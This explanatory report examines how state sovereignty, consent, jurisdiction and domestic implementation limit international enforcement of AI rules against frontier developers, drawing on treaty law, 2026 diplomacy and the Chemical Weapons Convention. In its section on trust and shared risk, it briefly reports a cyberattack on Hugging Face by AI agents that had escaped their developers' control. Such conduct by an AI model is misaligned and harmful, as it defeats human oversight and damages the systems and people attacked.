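# How state sovereignty limits the enforcement of international AI agreements against private companies

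## Why international law speaks to states and not to companies

International law governs relations between states. States make most of it by signing treaties, but it also includes custom, meaning long-standing practices that states treat as binding. A company cannot join a treaty between states. When governments agree to limit what companies do, the duty normally falls on the governments, and each must impose the limits on companies through its own law.

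This arrangement matters for artificial intelligence because private companies build the most capable systems. In late 2026, most of these companies, known as frontier developers, are headquartered in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) or China (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba). An agreement between governments about AI reaches one of these firms only through a state that has power over the firm.

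International law addresses states rather than companies because of sovereignty, which is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its legal independence from other states. Sovereignty lets a government bind the companies on its soil and prevents other governments from doing the same there. Some obstacles to an AI treaty follow from this legal rule, while others come from political choice, weak state capacity or the technology itself. This difference matters because better drafting can close a legal gap but does very little to help a government that has no inspectors.

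### The Westphalian model and its history

Textbooks usually trace state sovereignty to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. On the standard account, its treaties replaced the overlapping claims of emperor, church and princes with separate states, each holding exclusive authority inside its own borders. Political scientists call this picture of legally equal states with no authority above them the Westphalian model.

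The account is poor history. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, wrote that the Peace of Westphalia had almost nothing to do with the system that carries its name. The principle that rulers should stay out of one another's domestic affairs came from two eighteenth-century jurists, Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel. Latin American states, which were the weaker party in most of their dealings abroad, championed it in the nineteenth century, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, argues that scholars of international relations compare present trends with a largely imaginary past. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, traced the phrase "Westphalian system" through the literature and found that it came to mean state supremacy, territory and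 non-intervention only from the late 1960s.

Krasner shows that every major peace settlement since 1648, including Westphalia, breached the Westphalian model of sovereignty in some way, and that rulers have often signed away part of their autonomy because they expected to gain by it. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into a data centre would therefore not break with nearly four centuries of practice.

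The word "sovereignty" also covers several different things. Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999), separated four:

- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent territory that can make agreements.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. Krasner renamed it "Vattelian" in 2001, in deference to the history above.
- Domestic sovereignty is the authority structure inside a state, together with its ability to regulate what people there do.
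- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border.

A state can have one kind of sovereignty without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, yet no outside power ran its institutions. Eastern European states during the Cold War had full recognition while the Soviet Union penetrated their domestic structures. The members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that set a European court above their own authorities. For AI, the useful distinction is between authority and control. Suppose a government cannot tell whether a company has copied its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to a server abroad. The government still has the legal authority to regulate the company, but it lacks interdependence sovereignty, even though no other state has taken that away.

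Krasner also distinguished four ways in which rulers compromise their autonomy. Strong states can coerce weaker ones with threats, or impose terms on a state that is too weak to refuse. Governments can also compromise voluntarily, either through a convention, such as a human rights accord, which each follows regardless of what the others do, or through a contract, in which each accepts a limit on condition that the others keep theirs. A treaty that restrains AI development would most likely be a contract, and it would be fragile because one party's failure to control its companies would give every other party a reason to stop controlling its own.

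### Equality, non-intervention and consent

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gives these ideas their modern legal form. Article 2 bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members" and obliges them to fulfil their Charter duties in good faith. This equality is legal, so the smallest member has the same right as the largest to refuse a new treaty, despite their difference in power. Under Articles 3 and 4, only states can be members.

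Daugirdas (2026) argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that states grant companies and other private actors access to international organisations and can narrow it again. She cites an estimate that 56 percent of these organisations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 percent did two decades later. Private actors take part as funders, observers and consultants, and occasionally as members of a state's delegation. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was giving more to the World Health Organization than any member state except the United States. Developing states then led the effort to adopt a framework that regulates how the organisation deals with such donors.

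Non-intervention is harder to trace to a single clause. Writers often cite Article 2(7) of the Charter, which keeps the United Nations out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to peace. That clause restrains only the organisation. The matching duty between states comes from customary international law. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* describes it as a duty not to interfere in the internal or external affairs of other states, and gives the use of AI to influence another country's elections as an example of interference.

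Treaty duties come from consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, gave the classic statement of this principle in 1927, when it said that the rules that bind states "emanate from their own free will", as expressed in treaties or in usages that states accept as law. The Court concluded that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed, so anyone who claims that a state has a duty must show where the state accepted it.

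Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A third state is one that has not joined the treaty, and states that have joined can often withdraw. Companies are neither parties nor third states, so this rule does not cover them. A developer in a member country has no obligations under the treaty itself, though it may have many under the laws its government passes to comply with the treaty.

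### What a state may do beyond its borders

The 1927 judgment arose from a collision on the high seas between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship, in which people on the Turkish ship died. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested one of its French officers, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him together with the Turkish captain. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court found for Turkey on its president's casting vote.

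The Court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty permits it. It did not extend this bar to legislation and trials. A state may apply its own law, in its own courts, to things people did abroad, and it has wide discretion to do so unless a specific rule prohibits it. The place of the harm also supported Turkey's case, because the offence took effect on a Turkish ship. The Court likened the ship to Turkish territory, so Turkish courts could treat the offence as committed in Turkey.

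Lawyers today divide jurisdiction into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for persons or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel by inspection, seizure or arrest. Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code illustrates all three, although the Court did not use these labels and declined to rule on the statute as such. The article set penalties for foreigners who committed certain offences abroad against Turkey or its subjects, and it left their punishment to Turkish courts. It applied only if the authorities arrested the foreigner in Turkey. Turkey could make laws covering a Frenchman at sea, but its police could not arrest him in France.

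The permissive half of the judgment has had critics from the start. Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, objected to the idea that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established custom". The debate continues, and Wani (2026), writing in Japanese, re-examines the *Lotus* judgment to reassess the maxim it made famous. The outcome affects how far one country's AI law may reach developers elsewhere, but not the bar on exercising power in another state's territory. One government's inspectors cannot enter a data centre in another country, and its police cannot seize the chips there, unless the other government agrees. A treaty can therefore provide for inspections, as long as the state that hosts the data centre signs it.

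### Why a company has a nationality but no seat at the table

International law mostly treats a company as a national of a state. The leading case concerned Barcelona Traction, a company incorporated in Canada that operated in Spain through subsidiaries. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders. The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected the claim. A state may seek redress from another state that has wronged one of its nationals, a right known as diplomatic protection. The court held that for a company, this right traditionally belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, which in this case was Canada.

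Barcelona Traction had very little say in its own protection. According to the Court, a state that protects a company asserts the state's own right. The state alone decides whether to act, how far to go and when to stop, and a company that finds the effort inadequate has "no remedy in international law". Canada protested to Spain from 1948 but stopped acting around 1955, for reasons it never fully revealed, and this did not entitle Belgium to step in.

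The case concerned a company as victim, so it does not settle what duties companies have, but its premise still applies. The judges reasoned that international law has no corporate form of its own and must accept companies as domestic law creates them. A state can easily impose duties and penalties on a company that exists under its law, but a treaty between states does not bind that company by default. According to Just Security, treaties and custom bind states, while corporations have a "social responsibility" to respect human rights. A few treaties do apply to companies more directly, as exceptions that states chose to make.

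Corporate nationality also ties a company only loosely to a state. The judges described Barcelona Traction's incorporation in Canada as "an act of free choice" and found no generally accepted test of a genuine connection between a company and its state. According to a *Case Review* in the journal *Arbitration*, the question remained unsettled five decades later, as in disputes over Cypriot corporate investors, and modern investment treaties combine several criteria. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice, because a developer can incorporate in one country, keep its managers in another and run its computers in a third. The treaty therefore has to specify whether the answerable government is that of the home state, where the company is incorporated or has its headquarters, or that of a host state with its data centres, subsidiaries or staff.

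### From promise to penalty

Enforcing a treaty rule against a company takes five steps, and sovereignty bears on each of them differently.

1. Consent. A government joins the treaty. If it stays out, it has no duty under the treaty. That is a limit of law, though the decision to stay out is political.
2. Domestic law. The government turns its promise into a duty on companies, a process called national implementation. Other states cannot legislate in its place. A legislature may stall, or the regulator may lack staff, and neither problem is a rule of international law.
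3. Detection. Somebody has to learn that a company has done the forbidden thing. Foreign inspectors need permission to enter, and even with permission they face a technical problem, because a building full of chips does not reveal from the outside what the chips are calculating.
4. Finding of breach. The treaty partners have to establish that a state has failed in its duty. A company's misconduct is not automatically its government's, so this takes more than proof of what the company did.
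5. Response. The home state can punish the company, and other states can put pressure on a government that does not. Just Security calls the enforcement mechanisms of international law "notoriously scarce" and lists the Security Council, unilateral sanctions and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to make the responsible state comply).

An invented treaty, the example agreement, shows how the steps fit together. Its only rule is that no training run above 10^26 FLOP may start before an outside safety test, meaning one carried out by somebody other than the developer. The new model does not exist at that point, so the test has to examine the developer's plans, safeguards and earlier models. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication, and engineers use the total to measure training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into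 a model. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand of them would need about four months, so such a run takes place in a large data centre on some state's territory.

States A, B and C have joined the example agreement, and State D has not. Company X has its headquarters in State A, a data centre in State B and customers in State C. Suppose that X prepares a run above the threshold in State B without any test. A has authority over X's managers, and B has authority over the building. C may make rules about what X does elsewhere, within the discretion that the *Lotus* judgment allows, but its inspectors cannot enter the data centre without B's permission. D would owe the others nothing under the agreement even if X built its next data centre there. X itself has promised nothing to any of the four states. If the run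 goes ahead, C's complaint under the agreement lies against A or B, and C will have to show that one of those governments broke its commitments, not just that X started too early.

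## What states have agreed on AI, and why none can be bound against its will

Governments have barely taken the first of the five steps, consent, on AI. The treaty that has gone furthest had one ratification in late October 2026. Nearly everything else they have agreed on AI consists of declarations and talks that create no legal duty. International law would let them agree to much more, so their limited progress is mostly a political choice.

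### How a state joins, and on what terms

Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. The state accepts the treaty as binding when it later ratifies it, but domestic politics can prevent ratification. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty. The United States signed the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court in 2000, but in 2002 a new administration told the United Nations that it did not intend to join and had no legal obligations from its signature.

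Drafters also decide how many ratifications bring a treaty into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify. The United States and China have signed it but never ratified it, so it has never entered into force. Either country could block an AI treaty that required both to ratify, but a treaty without that requirement might take effect without the states where most frontier developers are based.

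A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that a treaty prohibits or that clash with its object and purpose. If a state exempts itself from a provision, the parties that accept the exemption may also rely on it in their dealings with that state. Negotiators can ban all reservations, but some governments will then stay out.

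Other treaties contain optional clauses that bind only the parties that separately accept them. One such clause, in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, lets states declare in advance that they accept the Court's jurisdiction, and most have not done so. The United States withdrew its declaration after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s, and China has none. Another state could therefore sue either country there over an AI treaty only if that country had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in the treaty, in another agreement or for the particular dispute.

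### Leaving: North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article X lets a party withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but it alone decides whether such events exist.

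North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium and asked to see more sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal that March, then suspended it in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In December 2002, during a dispute with Washington over uranium enrichment, it expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other governments thought it had to give a new three months' notice. The parties have never formally settled when, or even whether, North Korea left.

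The legal dispute was narrowly about the notice period and the reasons given, and hardly anyone denied that a right to withdraw existed. A state that leaves also remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party. North Korea still tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and it kept its weapons after the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal and imposed sanctions. A treaty without an exit clause would be harder to leave lawfully, because the Vienna Convention then presumes that there is no right to withdraw, and requires a year's notice where there is one. Governments that worry about their security seldom sign such a treaty.

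The Security Council is the main exception to the rule of consent. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can impose duties on every UN member, including those that object. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required all states to pass laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not those states had joined the relevant treaties. Members consented to this power when they accepted the Charter, but five of them kept a veto. The Council could in principle order most of the world to regulate AI companies, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each veto an order that bound them.

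Suppose State A has signed the example agreement but not ratified it. Company X faces no new limit yet, and A need only avoid acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose. Suppose A then ratifies with a reservation for models built for its armed forces. If States B and C accept the reservation, they gain the same exemption in their dealings with A, so the rule no longer covers military training runs on either side. If the exit clause requires three months' notice, as the NPT's does, A can give notice in January, and in April X can start an untested run on A's soil without A breaking any promise. X could not use its data centre in B, which is still bound to stop it, so it would need enough chips in A or in State D, which never joined. A two-year notice period would give B and C time to respond before an untested model existed, though A might then have refused to join.

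### What is on offer

| Instrument | Who has joined | Legally binding? | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU; only the EU had ratified by 23 October 2026 | Yes, for parties, once in force | Nothing directly; each party chooses how to cover them |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | No | Nothing |
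| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | No | Nothing |
| Finland–Norway Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | More than 30 countries, without the US and China | No | Safety protocols, testing before deployment, independent evaluation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China in 2025, open to all states | Only for states that join, and only if its founding text creates duties | No specific duties in the proposal |
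| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | US and China | Not a treaty | Nothing |
| Shenzhen summit pledge (November 2026) | US and China | No | Nothing |

Only the Finland–Norway call makes demands of companies, and it has no legal force. The only treaty on the list lets its parties decide what companies must do.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 in Vilnius, it opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature by members and non-members. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and was still the only party to have done so in October. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications,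 at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose (Council of the European Union, 2024). Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking other appropriate measures.

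The three declarations in the Dutch database differ widely in how they apply the convention to companies. The EU will cover companies through its AI Act, which governs firms that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Norway will apply the convention's own principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The United States has signed but has neither ratified nor filed a declaration, so the convention adds nothing to American developers' legal obligations at home.

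Before the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors to an equal extent, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the way the treaty covers private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. This explanation is plausible, because a flexible clause let governments with very different domestic laws sign one document.

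The convention also leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Even if all 21 signatories ratified it, it would mostly not cover a large training run inside a company.

### Declarations and new bodies

The UN has so far created forums on AI and left rulemaking to governments. Its scientific panel, which is meant to give governments shared evidence, released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. According to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*, the Global Dialogue is a place for governments and others to exchange ideas, with formal meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company or give orders to a state.

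The Finland–Norway call came out on the same day as the panel's brief. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), and Regroup Playbook, a newsletter, later reported support from more than 30 countries. The signatories want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that they ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

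That request is far weaker than a call for a regulator. The call does not include a pause or a slowdown, according to *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS that relays an account by Politico. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he personally preferred a body like the IAEA inside the UN system, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it belonged to the UN. The United States and China did not sign.

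In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. At the Security Council in September 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'*. He also said that technology giants should submit to regulation by law and public oversight. A government can hold that view without accepting any foreign check on its own companies.

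Regroup Playbook lists further proposals that other governments brought to the General Assembly that month: a UN convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore, global principles from the United Kingdom, and mandatory testing and incident reporting from Germany and Singapore. It favours a body modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose member states agree on common technical standards that national regulators apply and enforce. A state that cannot comply may notify the organisation of the difference. Airlines operate almost everywhere under similar rules, although the organisation has no police and each state remains sovereign over its own airspace.

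### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his government rejected every effort to build a "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, which is President Trump's new name for AI. Kratsios had made the same objection to "bureaucracies and centralized control" in New Delhi that February, according to Common Dreams.

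One reason he gave in New York was that the government had already acted. *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, from MeriTalk, reports that he cited work with frontier developers on testing new capabilities, clearinghouses that coordinate the repair of security flaws, and guidance on using existing law against harmful uses. He therefore saw the technology's advance as no reason to pause it or to add new international structures. He also argued on democratic grounds that Americans' elected representatives would regulate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Prosperity, he said, would come from sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, not from a global regulator. He accepted dialogue as long as it did not drift towards governance.

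The democratic argument is strong against a body that could issue binding rules without further consent. It is much weaker against an ordinary treaty, because the Senate would have to approve it and Congress could write the law that carried it out, so Americans' representatives would still be regulating on their behalf. The list of domestic measures is less persuasive, because it gives other countries no way to check what American companies do. Nonzero argues against Kratsios in *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* that sovereignty offers no protection from a pandemic that somebody abroad creates with the help of AI, or from a self-replicating cyberweapon. Aviation weakens his argument about prosperity, since common safety rules helped that industry grow. But national regulators applied those rules, which is closer to his model than to a world authority.

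The administration leaves some room for cooperation. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, acknowledged that coordination on certain threats could be useful (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). Later that month he unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which IANS described as an alternative to global governance, based on partnerships among free-market economies (*US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

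At the same Security Council meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic departed from their home government's position by urging international cooperation on the technology's risks and saying that no single actor should dominate it, according to Anews, in *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). Their support had no legal effect, because companies cannot consent to a treaty.

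### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Two days after the speech, the same administration announced an agreement on AI with China, its main rival. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, used a White House fact sheet to report the outcome of Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

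An AI channel between two governments fits Kratsios's position because it puts no authority above either of them. It also has a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but the hotline itself restrained neither side's weapons. An AI channel would likewise restrain no company, and a government could report only the incidents that its companies had disclosed or its own agencies had found.

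The next meeting of the two presidents, in Shenzhen on 19 November, added little. Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

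### What arms-control history supports

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, who study the international governance of AI, argue that there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They are less hopeful about the record of nuclear and biological arms control than supporters of an AI treaty, who often cite it. If they are right and advanced AI has no substitute, a treaty that seriously restricted it would be the first of its kind.

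Many arms control agreements have required states to give up little that they needed. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, both had nuclear arsenals that made germ weapons largely redundant, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ programme anyway. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground nuclear tests. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit took little away, because missiles on the ground could already reach their targets. The closest attempt at a more demanding agreement came in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, on condition that no veto could shield a violator. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted American disarmament first and refused to lose its veto.

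Two treaties are harder to fit into this pattern. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships, then the chief measure of naval strength, and largely stopped building new ones for a decade. Their rivalry moved to cruisers, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences, the only way to stop a missile in flight. That treaty lasted until the United States left in 2002. But missile defences worked poorly in 1972, so it is doubtful that either side gave up anything powerful.

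These cases do not refute the claim, but partly because the words "clear" and "ready" make it hard to refute. In hindsight, one can nearly always find a substitute, and since 1945 nuclear weapons have served as a substitute for almost everything. The claim should therefore carry only moderate weight.

It also says more about giving up a technology than about setting limits on it. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range nuclear missiles. Neither had a substitute for them, but both accepted the caps because each kept enough missiles to deter the other. A rule that requires testing before large training runs looks more like those caps than like a ban, because every party can still build powerful models. The comparison weakens if no level of AI capability is enough. A state with a secure nuclear deterrent gains little from more warheads, but a government that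 expects each advance in AI to speed up the next may see no level at which it can safely stop.

### Trust and shared risk

In *Foreign Policy* in November 2026, Matthew Kroenig called cooperation with China on AI control a fantasy. He argues that until Beijing can be trusted, Washington should push ahead and win the race, according to the summary in *Trump's Axis of Ignorance*, a roundup of articles from Homeland Security News Wire. The same roundup lists a Vox piece by Kylie Jones on whether nuclear arms control could be a model for AI. According to its summary, governments that manage the dangers will not have removed them, but greater transparency is still possible.

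The United States did not trust the Soviet Union in 1972 either, but the two signed missile agreements that each could check by counting launch sites from satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on it. Distrust therefore defeats an agreement mainly where nobody can check compliance. Kroenig's case is strongest here, because software is easier to copy and hide than a missile silo. Regroup Playbook favours international rules but concedes that nuclear-style verification of AI is close to impossible. Large training runs may be easier to watch than software in general because they need a great deal of hardware.

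Those who expect agreement argue that China and the United States face the same danger. Stubb told Politico that some kind of guardrails would serve both countries. The text he launched with Norway's prime minister cited a recent cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. That attack, on the software platform Hugging Face in July, involved an American company's own systems. A government that fears such accidents has reason to require tests whatever its rival does, and loses little by sharing what it learns.

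The other fear, that the rival will get ahead, has the opposite effect. A government that fears this has to be sure its rival is restrained before it slows its own companies. Trump expressed this fear at the General Assembly, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Beijing talks more about human control, but it did not join the Finland–Norway call either. So far the two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, which each can do without trusting the other or asking anything of its companies.

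## How a treaty becomes a rule that a company must obey

A state that ratifies a treaty owes a duty to other states, but its companies can usually carry on as before until it changes its domestic law. Normally the legislature passes a statute restricting the conduct, and a regulator enforces it. Licensing or reporting requirements let the regulator identify which companies to watch, and penalties give those companies a reason to comply. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach, so a state whose legislature refuses to act can be in breach even though its companies are acting lawfully.

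### Why a court may not apply a ratified treaty

In the United Kingdom, a treaty creates no rights or duties in domestic courts until Parliament passes a statute. The Dutch constitution lets some treaty provisions bind people directly once the government has published them. The United States constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect as domestic law on ratification.

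The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas for murder. The authorities had not told him of his right under a consular treaty to have Mexico's consulate informed of his arrest. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which held in 2004 that Medellín and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then declared that state courts would carry out the decision. A Texas court refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

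Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions in its own cases. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the US Supreme Court majority read those words as a commitment to act later through the political branches, rather than as an order to judges. The International Court's decision bound the United States internationally, but it could not override Texas law unless Congress passed a statute. The President could not make it binding on Texas either, because turning such a treaty into domestic law is up to Congress. Three justices dissented, arguing that the treaty obligation already bound American courts. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of its international duty.

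An AI treaty would probably also be unenforceable in an American court until Congress passed a law to implement it. Governments tend to write such treaties in the form "each party shall ensure", which implies that each party will pass its own statute, and even a self-executing treaty would not create a regulator or set fines. The treaty would therefore need approval from two-thirds of the Senate and then a bill passed by both houses. A president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement and its implementing law together by simple majority, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. This avoids the two-thirds vote, but Congress must still be willing to regulate developers.

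### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the most complete model for a treaty that has to cover private industry. Companies use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics, and thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, to make inks. A treaty covering only armies would have left out these factories, and a total ban on the chemicals would have shut them down.

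Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the government-run US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. The state must back this prohibition with criminal law and name a National Authority to deal with other parties and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to individuals. If a company makes a nerve agent at a foreign plant, the duty to stop it falls on the state where the plant is located. An AI treaty that copied this clause would leave a gap for developers that train their models abroad.

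Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but requires them to declare the relevant plants every year and give international inspectors access.

Governments carried out these articles at different speeds. Three years before the convention took effect, Australia passed a statute that provided for permits, notifications, record-keeping and national inspectors (Australian Government, 1994). Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996. The United States ratified in April 1997, but Congress did not pass an implementing act until October 1998, and the detailed regulations followed in December 1999. American chemical companies therefore had no detailed rules on what to declare for more than two and a half years after ratification.

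The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1998) makes the State Department the US National Authority under the convention and defines a "person" to include a corporation. Much of the act protects companies from the treaty's inspectors. A firm can seek compensation from the US government if an inspector leaks its trade secrets, and the government must then impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreigners responsible. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

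The penalties for companies are modest. In the federal regulations, eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* sets the current maximums at $48,119 for refusing an inspection, with each day counted as a separate violation, and $9,624 for failing to keep or submit a record. A company that shut inspectors out for a year would owe at most about $17.6 million in civil penalties, although a wilful refusal can also bring a year in prison. Making a chemical weapon is a much more serious crime and can carry a life sentence if somebody dies.

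### From tonnes to a duty to report

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger as weapons and their value to industry. The treaty's verification annex sets the annual quantities that trigger a duty, in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* gives the thresholds for ordinary organic chemicals outside the schedules.

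| Category | Examples | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Nearly all production; no state may hold more than 1 tonne in total | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Amiton, PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
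| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many bulk industrial chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that reaches a lower threshold must tell its government what it is doing, and one that reaches a higher threshold must open its plant to inspectors. NACWC's *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority, gives the general rule that the higher threshold is ten times the lower, though for Schedule 3 chemicals the ratio is nearer seven. States must also declare expected work with Schedule 2 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, and any later addition at least five days before the work starts. In practice, a factory manager has to report set quantities on a form by a deadline. The UK government (2025),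 for instance, tells firms the exact amounts at which electronic declarations become mandatory.

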